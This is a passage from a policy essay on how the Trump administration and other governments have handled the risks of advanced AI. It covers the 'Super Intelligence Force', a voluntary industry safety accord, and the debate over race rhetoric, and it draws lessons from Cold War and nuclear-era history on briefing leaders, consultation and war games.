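On 4 October, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate the government's work on AI. Its leaders are Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence; Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief; and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. They report to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to CNN's *Trump announces leadership of AI task force* (2026). Vance and Bessent are also members, according to Carter's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (2026).

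The group gives AI issues a direct route to the president's office, which they lacked when advisers were fighting over the June order. However, Stan points out that the group has no budget or statutory authority, so it can coordinate and recommend but cannot compel anyone to act. Ferguson's agency was also investigating OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the companies the group has to work with.

The Force has 120 days to do its work, according to *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026). 24 Chasa, a Bulgarian newspaper citing the *Wall Street Journal*, says it will produce a report on the risks and opportunities of AI, with decisions about the federal government's responsibilities. If the 120 days began on the day of the announcement, they end on 1 February 2027. That is quick for a government, but at the recent pace, effective compute at the frontier would more than double in that time,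 so the models in use when the Force reports may be much more capable than those in use when it started.

Kupor has given the best indication of the White House AI task force's thinking. In a 12 October interview, reported in MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*, he said the task force was considering how the government could check companies' safety claims itself, rather than simply wait for them to report that they had done the work. Kupor suggested in Curi's article that regulation might end up divided among several federal agencies.

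On 5 November, the Justice Department launched its own task force to protect American AI from foreign states, criminals and fraud, according to Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). Engadget expects the Democratic majorities elected that week to investigate the AI companies, which would give Congress more influence over AI than it had in 2026.

CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that on 3 December officials met the companies that had signed the accord and agreed on deadlines for its promises. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for monitoring its models. By 31 January 2027, the companies are to have minimum standards for their internal controls and "will aim to have" an independent board committee review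 compliance.

These dates partly answer Stan's criticism by giving the accord a timetable, though it still has no penalties. But the last deadline falls a day before the Force's 120 days would end. Unless the companies act early or the Force reports late, officials will have to decide how far they can rely on self-policing before they have seen much of it.

### The administration's own case

In Curi's article, Trump official Kupor denied that the administration was ignoring the problem. He argued that fixed rules could become obsolete almost at once and have unintended effects, and said that everyone in the administration agreed on the need to win. CNN likewise describes Trump as openly putting outpacing China and preserving the economic gains from AI above public concern about safety. A critic could therefore think his priorities mistaken without thinking them careless.

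Kupor's point about obsolete rules is a good objection to laws that specify tests or thresholds. A law written in 2023 based on the size of training runs, for example, would have missed much of what makes later systems dangerous. His point is a weaker objection to giving an agency lasting authority to demand information and choose its own tests, because the agency could change the tests every month.

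Sacks argues that almost any guardrail would concentrate power in a few large companies and give China a chance to overtake the United States. The claim about concentration is plausible because compliance has fixed costs. A $5 million safety audit would cost a company with $50 billion in revenue 0.01% of that revenue, but it would cost a company with $50 million in revenue 10%. A rule could avoid most of this problem by applying only to the most powerful models, whose developers are already rich, but it would still hinder a small company trying to catch up.

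The strength of the half of the argument about China depends on what the rule requires. If the draft Trump dropped had made companies submit their models for the same 30 days that the June order allows, it would have delayed each release by at most a month, compared with a lead over China that Trump puts at about a year. Companies could also have kept using the models for their own research while they waited, so the lead that matters most for an intelligence explosion might not have shrunk at all. Kupor's reply that adversaries would continue to advance is a much stronger objection to a pause of a year or more.

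The administration also relies on existing law. Sacks says liability already gives companies enough reason to prevent harm. Kupor and other officials argue that when an outside auditor reports to a company's board, securities law makes the findings hard to ignore, because a company that hides a serious problem from its investors can face lawsuits and penalties. This could work well for ordinary failures. But securities law mainly requires honesty towards investors, who may be willing to take a risk that falls on everyone else. Liability is also limited, because no company could pay for a catastrophe that cost more than the company was worth.

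### Whether the record shows inattention

Judging how Trump reached these decisions requires separating what he and his officials have said openly from what others have said about them.

| What happened | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's warning divided senior advisers | Mostly unnamed sources |
| Early drafts made sharing models compulsory | Unnamed sources |
| Trump dropped a draft in May | His own remarks |
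| A call from Sacks came before he dropped it | Unnamed sources |
| The June order made reviews voluntary | The order itself |
| Trump is not concerned about extinction and puts the lead at a year | His answers to reporters |
| The Commerce Department has reviewed leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google | Unnamed sources |
| The accord and the Force | Public documents and announcements |

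Trump's decision is on the public record, but most of the evidence about how he made it comes from anonymous sources. People who lose an argument inside a government often talk to reporters, and they may exaggerate how casually the decision was made. However, Trump's comment about a "blocker" supports the central point that he stopped the draft because he thought it would hold the industry back.

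The administration as a whole did fairly well at examining real alternatives. Officials considered compulsory sharing, the Defense Production Act, a new regulator and a voluntary scheme, but it is less clear that Trump himself compared them. Truman's subordinates also considered several ways of using the atomic bomb, and few of those choices reached him.

Trump's advisers disagreed about oversight, and some of those who wanted more of it, such as Bessent and Wiles, were among the most senior people around him. The call from Sacks is worrying because, if Trump dropped the draft without hearing from the people who wrote it, the last person to reach him decided the matter. But he signed a compromise a few weeks later, so the other side evidently still had access to him. There is little sign that he has weighed the arguments about loss of control and extinction. Calling a warning a hoax dismisses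 the people who make it without engaging with their reasons.

Trump has returned to the subject as facts changed. The June order followed Mythos, and the accord and the Force followed the break-ins at Hugging Face and elsewhere. Each time he changed the means but kept the aim of staying ahead of China. When a reporter asked about extinction, he answered by talking about China, much as Truman in 1950 asked only whether the Soviet Union could build a hydrogen bomb.

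A president's answer to a reporter is poor evidence of his private views, since a leader has good reason to sound confident about an industry that supports the stock market. But Trump has spent time on AI and has a consistent view about regulation and competition that many informed people share, so the record as a whole does not fit simple inattention. The case for inattention is stronger on the narrower question of whether the United States could keep control of the AI it is racing to build.

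### How other governments compare

China's leaders have set aside time for AI more formally. The Politburo, the Communist Party's top decision-making group after its Standing Committee, holds regular study sessions with a lecture by an expert. It devoted sessions to AI in October 2018 and April 2025. At the second, Zheng Nanning, a computer scientist at Xi'an Jiaotong University, lectured. According to the official account, Xi said AI brought unprecedented risks as well as opportunities, and called for early warning and emergency response systems.

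A study session ensures that the country's most powerful people spend some time on the same subject and hear from at least one scientist. But the party chooses the expert and decides what to publish afterwards, so outsiders cannot tell whether anyone disagreed. Two sessions in about six and a half years is also not much for a technology that changes every few months, although leaders surely discuss AI elsewhere.

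In spring 2025, Canada's Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister and cabinet, co-hosted a full-day exercise on AI scenarios with CIGI, a Canadian think tank. The resulting report, *AI National Security Scenarios*, recommends that governments start assessing the most challenging scenarios immediately because they are becoming more plausible and might arrive soon. Holding the exercise in the prime minister's own department brings it closer to the people who decide, though having officials attend for a day is not the same as having the prime minister attend.

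Corporate Europe Observatory, which monitors lobbying, counted 97 senior meetings on AI at the European Commission in 2023. Industry attended 84 of them, civil society groups 12 and academics one. Commission officials can also read academic work, but the figures are some evidence that they rarely hear disagreement directly from experts. The EU nevertheless regulates AI much more heavily than the United States does, and according to Stan, it ratified a Council of Europe treaty on AI in May 2026.

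Britain is the clearest example of a leader paying close attention to AI without moving to regulate it. In 2023, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak met the heads of the leading AI companies, hosted an international summit on AI safety and set up what is now AISI. He said publicly that, in the most unlikely but extreme cases, humanity could lose control of AI completely. He also said that Britain would not rush to regulate, because governments could not write sensible laws for something they did not yet understand. His policy on binding rules was close to Trump's, though he took the danger far more seriously and spent money on studying it.

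Labour promised in its 2024 manifesto to regulate the companies developing the most powerful models, then repeatedly delayed the bill. By December 2025, more than 100 members of the two houses of Parliament, about 7%, had supported a ControlAI campaign for binding rules. A similar share of Congress had discussed AGI or loss of control by mid-2026, but the two figures measure different things, because a member can sign a campaign's statement after one short meeting without preparing even the few sentences needed to speak about AGI in a hearing.

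## Whether more attention from leaders would lower the risk

Briefing politicians on superintelligence could make them less cautious, although the people who do it, such as ControlAI in Britain, usually hope for the opposite. A leader who learns that AI might bring world domination may decide to race for it, hide the country's progress or attack a rival that seems close to achieving it.

### How attention can raise the risk

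*Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defined an attention hazard as a risk that comes from drawing attention to a powerful idea, even one that is already public. Someone who wants to do harm has many methods to choose from, and public worry about one of them narrows the search.

Stalin's reaction to Hiroshima roughly fits this definition. His spies had reported on the American bomb for years, and a small Soviet project was already under way. Two weeks after the attack, he put the project under a special committee led by Lavrentiy Beria, the head of the NKVD, the Soviet interior ministry, and gave it enormous resources. The attack gave him new information by proving that the bomb worked, but it also moved an idea he already knew about to the top of his priorities.

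Bostrom's term covers only true information. But a leader who wrongly believes that a lead in AI would bring domination may react in the same way as if it were true. *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2018) considers the risks of race rhetoric as well as those of an actual race, and warns that developers may cut corners on safety and that conflict may become more likely. CNAS's *Killer Apps* (2019) likewise treats talk of an "AI arms race" as a source of significant new risks.

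Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum fear that if the United States races to build advanced AI, it could push China into racing too. China's response would then seem to confirm the fear that started the race.

A project started out of this kind of fear can also continue after evidence shows the fear was unfounded. Szilárd and Einstein warned Roosevelt that Germany might build an atomic bomb, but in 1942 the German authorities decided against an all-out effort. In November 1944, American investigators found papers in Strasbourg showing that Germany was nowhere near a bomb. The Manhattan Project continued because by then the United States had other reasons to want the weapon. Joseph Rotblat is the only scientist known to have left the project because Germany had no bomb.

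If more attention convinces leaders to take superintelligence seriously, it may lower the risk of losing control of AI but raise the risk of preventive war. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, expect many policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, which makes them less likely to start a preventive war over it but more likely to underestimate the danger of losing control.

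As an example with invented numbers, suppose a leader who has never thought about superintelligence faces a 10% risk of catastrophe. If a briefing makes the leader careful, the risk falls to 5%. If the leader remembers only that AI could bring domination, it rises to 20%. The briefing then lowers the risk on average only if the chance of the bad reaction is below one in three. The content of a briefing therefore matters as much as whether it happens.

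### What Aschenbrenner's essay and the commission changed

Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay series is a well-known attempt to bring the race argument to Washington, but there is little public evidence that it changed a decision. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say only that it was reportedly influential in American policy circles. Ivanka Trump recommended it on social media in September 2024, but she held no government post in her father's second term, and her recommendation does not show that he read it or acted on it.

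American officials were also thinking about AI as a contest with China before the essay appeared. The Biden administration restricted exports of advanced chips to China in October 2022, twenty months earlier. Amadori and colleagues quote a press account in which Biden's senior officials kept bringing up China in every private conversation about AI. The essay may have persuaded some people that the two countries were competing for superintelligence and not just for a stronger technology industry.

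In November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. It wanted the government to offer multiyear contracts to AI, cloud and data centre companies and give AI the highest priority in defence procurement. Aschenbrenner had predicted a government AGI project five months earlier, but the timing alone does not show that he influenced the commission.

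Congress did not create such a programme in 2025. That November, Trump launched the Genesis Mission, an Energy Department programme to use AI in scientific research, and in his order he compared its urgency to that of the Manhattan Project. The mission had a different aim from the programme the commission proposed, so the comparison with the Manhattan Project has spread more easily than the policy.

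Many specialists dislike the comparison with the Manhattan Project. On 18 September 2025, the Federation of American Scientists, a policy group that atomic scientists founded in 1945, held a roundtable on AGI in the US Capitol for about 80 people. According to the federation's *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026), participants pointed out that the Manhattan Project depended on secrecy, central control and government dominance, whereas private companies lead AI development in many countries. They thought a state-led effort to build AGI would be infeasible and might make matters worse. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on powerful AI, paid for the event, so the participants were not a neutral sample of expert opinion.

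### Whether silence would be safer

Leaders already hear the race argument, and it would go unopposed if its critics avoided discussing AI with them, as people who worry about attention hazards might prefer. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes technology companies making the argument in newspaper advertisements, white papers and congressional hearings. According to Foreign Affairs' *The Myth of the AI Race*, the Trump administration's 2025 action plan treats AI as a contest with a single finish line and a single winner. In September 2026, Trump declared, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

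A leader who has heard only the argument for domination already faces the 20% risk in the example. A briefing that has some chance of making this leader careful, and otherwise changes nothing, would lower the expected risk.

Trying to keep the subject quiet could also backfire. Bostrom warned that an adversary who notices an attempt to hide an idea may conclude that the idea is valuable. In 1942, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission. He concluded that they were working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin urging him to start a Soviet project. Stalin approved one later that year, partly because of the missing articles and partly because of reports from spies.

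Silence may also lower the quality of the advice leaders do get. Bostrom observed that serious researchers may avoid topics that attract cranks, to protect their reputations. If the most careful people stay away from superintelligence, politicians will hear about it mainly from enthusiasts and companies with something to sell.

The case for speaking up is weaker outside the United States. According to Ó hÉigeartaigh, people promote the strong version of the race story almost entirely in the West, so an American campaign about world domination could give Chinese leaders a fear they do not yet have. The case is also weaker for discussing operational details, because people can answer the race argument without explaining when a rival's AI project would be easiest to attack.

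### Bohr's attempt to persuade Churchill and Roosevelt

In 1944, the Danish physicist Niels Bohr tried to persuade Churchill and Roosevelt to tell the Soviet Union about the atomic bomb before using it, without sharing the design. He expected the Soviets to build their own bomb eventually, and thought an early approach offered the best chance of international control. Felix Frankfurter, a Supreme Court justice, took Bohr's ideas to Roosevelt, who seemed interested.

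Bohr met Churchill on 16 May for about half an hour. Churchill spent much of the time arguing with his scientific adviser, Lord Cherwell, and Bohr later said that he and Churchill had not even spoken the same language. Roosevelt met Bohr for more than an hour in August and seemed sympathetic. But in September, at Roosevelt's home in Hyde Park, the two leaders signed a memorandum that rejected telling the world about the bomb to prepare for an international agreement. They also ordered inquiries to make sure that Bohr leaked nothing, "particularly to the Russians".

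The memorandum is unusually good evidence of a link between information and a decision, because it names Bohr and rejects his proposal after Roosevelt and Churchill had both heard his argument. It does not show whether Roosevelt ever agreed with Bohr, and he often let visitors leave thinking he agreed with them. Churchill wanted to keep the bomb an Anglo-American secret and had little interest in a plan to give up that secrecy.

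Bohr's attempt may even have hardened Churchill and Roosevelt's position, because it led them to put their commitment to secrecy in writing. They also didn't know that Klaus Fuchs and other spies were already telling Moscow about the project, so the secret Churchill wanted to protect was partly gone. A better briefing would have included the possibility that the Soviets already knew. Even then, Stalin might have built a bomb whatever the Americans and British offered him.

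### Reagan's change of view

Ronald Reagan is the more encouraging example. In October 1983, he watched *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas, and wrote in his diary that it had left him "greatly depressed". Later that autumn, military leaders briefed him on the American plan for nuclear war, and he called the briefing a most sobering experience. In November, NATO rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer who spied for Britain, later reported that the exercise had alarmed Moscow.

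Reagan wrote in his diary on 18 November that the Soviets were so afraid of attack that the United States should tell them nobody intended one. In January 1984, he gave a conciliatory speech about the two countries' shared interest in avoiding war. The political scientist Beth Fischer argued in *The Reagan Reversal* (1997) that Reagan changed his policy toward the Soviets before Mikhail Gorbachev took power in March 1985, and that the events of autumn 1983 were a large part of the reason.

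The diary shows what Reagan saw and how he reacted at the time, but other causes may explain the policy. He had disliked nuclear weapons for decades, and he had met the Soviet ambassador in February 1983 to explore better relations. His secretary of state, George Shultz, favoured talks, and an election was approaching. Reagan also needed a willing partner, and the two countries did not sign their treaty banning intermediate-range missiles until December 1987, when Gorbachev led the Soviet Union.

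Reagan's concern about nuclear war did not always make his policy less threatening. In March 1983, he announced a plan for missile defences that he hoped would make nuclear weapons obsolete. The Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, called it an attempt to disarm the Soviet Union. Soviet leaders had reason to worry that a country with good defences could strike first with less fear of retaliation.

Computer security shows a clearer link between information and action. In June 1983, Reagan saw *WarGames*, a film in which a teenager breaks into a military computer, and asked General John Vessey whether this could really happen. Vessey looked into it and reported that the problem was much worse than Reagan thought. In *Dark Territory* (2016), the journalist Fred Kaplan traces a September 1984 presidential directive on computer security to that question. Reagan could act on the answer by himself, whereas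 Bohr's proposal required two suspicious governments to trust a third.

### What the Capitol roundtable proposed

The Federation of American Scientists drew six policy options from the roundtable, without claiming that every participant supported them.

| Option | Problem it addresses |
|---|---|
| Define warning signs by what AI can do, such as automating research | Officials argue about the term AGI and miss the change |
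| Let the government test advanced models itself | Leaders depend on companies for the facts |
| Plan and hold war games for AI emergencies | Leaders have to improvise |
| Set up trusted channels for companies to report incidents | Warnings arrive late or not at all |
| Create a central office to coordinate work on AI risk | Each agency sees only part of the problem |
| Coordinate with allies on AI and its supply chain | Governments surprise one another |

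Participants described such preparations as "no-regrets" steps because they would be useful whether AGI arrived soon or much later. The description is broadly fair, although a secret war game about attacking a rival's data centres could do harm if the rival heard about it. Nobody has tested the options in an AI crisis, so the evidence has to come from similar arrangements for other dangers.

### Independent briefings and standing advisers

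Regular briefings would help a leader learn about AI before having to make decisions, but they can also make a mistake worse. A US presidential commission on intelligence concluded in 2005 that the daily reports on Iraq's weapons before the 2003 war had been more alarmist and less nuanced than the main intelligence assessment. Repetition made the evidence look stronger than it was. Briefers on AI should therefore include people who disagree, and leaders should ask each of them what evidence would change their mind.

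A standing adviser can give a leader a second opinion when a powerful agency wants a particular answer. In 1957, the physicists Edward Teller and Ernest Lawrence told President Eisenhower that further nuclear tests would let the United States build bombs with much less fallout. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik that October, Eisenhower appointed a full-time science adviser and brought a committee of scientists into the White House. In 1958, the committee advised him that a test ban would favour the United States. He proposed technical talks with the Soviets that April, and testing stopped in late 1958 for almost three years.

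Eisenhower's policy changed shortly after the advice did, although public fear of fallout and a temporary Soviet halt to testing also put pressure on him. The committee lasted only until 1973, when President Nixon abolished it after some of its members had publicly opposed his plans for missile defence and a supersonic airliner. An adviser on AI whom a president can dismiss at any time may be reluctant to disagree.

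The central office would resemble the National Counterterrorism Center, which combines information from many agencies. Congress gave the centre a legal basis in 2004, but it did not stop a man from boarding a flight to Detroit with a bomb in his underwear on Christmas Day 2009. Agencies already had several pieces of information about him, including a warning from his father. A Senate committee found that the centre was not organised well enough to do its job. An office for AI risk would need access to weak warnings and staff with time to investigate them.

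### Preparing options and rehearsing them

In Sytsma's economic model, intervention becomes less effective as the gap widens, so he recommends preparing options and analysis in advance to help a government respond quickly without acting rashly. His simulations concern a follower trying to restrain a leader, so applying the result to political attention is an inference. The result could also frighten a follower into acting too soon, especially if an attack is the only option its officials have prepared.

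Governments do use plans they have prepared. In April 2008, two US Treasury officials wrote a short "break the glass" plan for a banking crisis. It recommended buying troubled assets from banks and listed direct investment in the banks as an alternative. The Treasury started from this plan when the crisis came that September, and soon switched to direct investment. A plan for AI could include several responses to a rival's sudden advance, such as dispersing missile launchers, offering inspections or requesting urgent talks.

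A government with only one plan may be worse off than one that has no plan and has to work out what to do. On 1 August 1914, Kaiser Wilhelm wanted to send the German army only against Russia, because he believed that Britain would keep France out of the war. His chief of staff, Helmuth von Moltke, told him that the army could not improvise such a change. The Kaiser's belief about Britain proved false within hours, but the military timetable had already narrowed his choices.

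Rehearsals can reveal this kind of problem if the people who would make the decisions take part. In 1983, Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger and General Vessey secretly joined Proud Prophet, a war game that tested actual American strategies. It ended in a simulated nuclear war with about half a billion deaths. The strategist Paul Bracken later wrote that the game led the Pentagon to abandon several ideas about fighting a limited nuclear war. His account is plausible, but he was involved in the game, which gave him a reason to think it mattered.

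Finding a problem does not ensure that anyone will fix it. In 2019, the US health department ran Crimson Contagion, an exercise simulating an influenza pandemic that began in China. Participants found that agencies were unsure who was in charge and that the country could not quickly produce enough protective equipment. Both problems appeared again when Covid-19 arrived a few months later. RAND's AI exercises have also identified capabilities the government lacks, and a useful way to judge the exercises is by how many of those capabilities the government builds.

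### Consultation before irreversible steps

A rule requiring consultation would make it harder for one adviser to settle a decision with a phone call. In April 1954, President Eisenhower's secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, asked congressional leaders to support air strikes to rescue French troops at Dien Bien Phu in Vietnam. They refused unless allies joined. Britain declined, and the United States stayed out. Historians disagree about how much Eisenhower wanted to intervene, but the meeting gave people outside his administration a chance to object.

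Presidents can also satisfy a consultation rule without listening. The War Powers Resolution of 1973 requires the president to consult Congress "in every possible instance" before sending forces into hostilities. In April 1986, Reagan told congressional leaders about an air attack on Libya when the bombers were already on their way. A rule for AI would need to name the steps it covers, such as attacking a rival's data centre or taking over a company, and require consultation before preparations are too advanced to stop. It would also need an exception for responding to an attack already in progress, and leaders might be tempted to stretch that exception.

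The Federation of American Scientists adds that governments should consult allies before major actions affecting AI supply chains. Consultation would bring in people who do not depend on the leader for their jobs, but it would also spread sensitive information, which would give a leader planning secret sabotage a strong excuse not to consult them.

### Slowing development to gain time

Slower development would give leaders more time, while the other remedies help them use the time they have. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that legislation, public debate and changes to institutions take time and cannot speed up as much as AI research might. A race also encourages secrecy, which makes it harder for legislators and the public to discuss what a government is doing.

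Biologists have shown that a pause can be useful. In July 1974, Paul Berg and other leading researchers asked scientists to postpone certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. They met at Asilomar in California the following February to agree on safety measures, and the US government issued detailed guidelines in 1976. Relatively few laboratories could do the experiments at the time, and no country expected the results to help it dominate the world. An AI pause would face much stronger commercial and military pressure.

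A country in the lead might still benefit from moving more slowly. Bostrom noted that a country may be able to keep only about one generation of military technology secret. Suppose rivals copy each generation when the leader introduces the next. If the leader introduces a new generation every two years, it stays two years ahead. If it introduces one every year, it stays only one year ahead, and both sides reach more dangerous weapons sooner. This argument fails if a rival can overtake without copying, or if one more generation would be decisive.

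Leaders would also have to spend some of the extra time on AI. A president who can spare ten hours a month for AI would gain sixty hours from a six-month delay, enough to hear from several experts who disagree and take part in a rehearsal. A president who spent none of those hours on AI would understand the decision no better than before, though officials would still have six more months to prepare.
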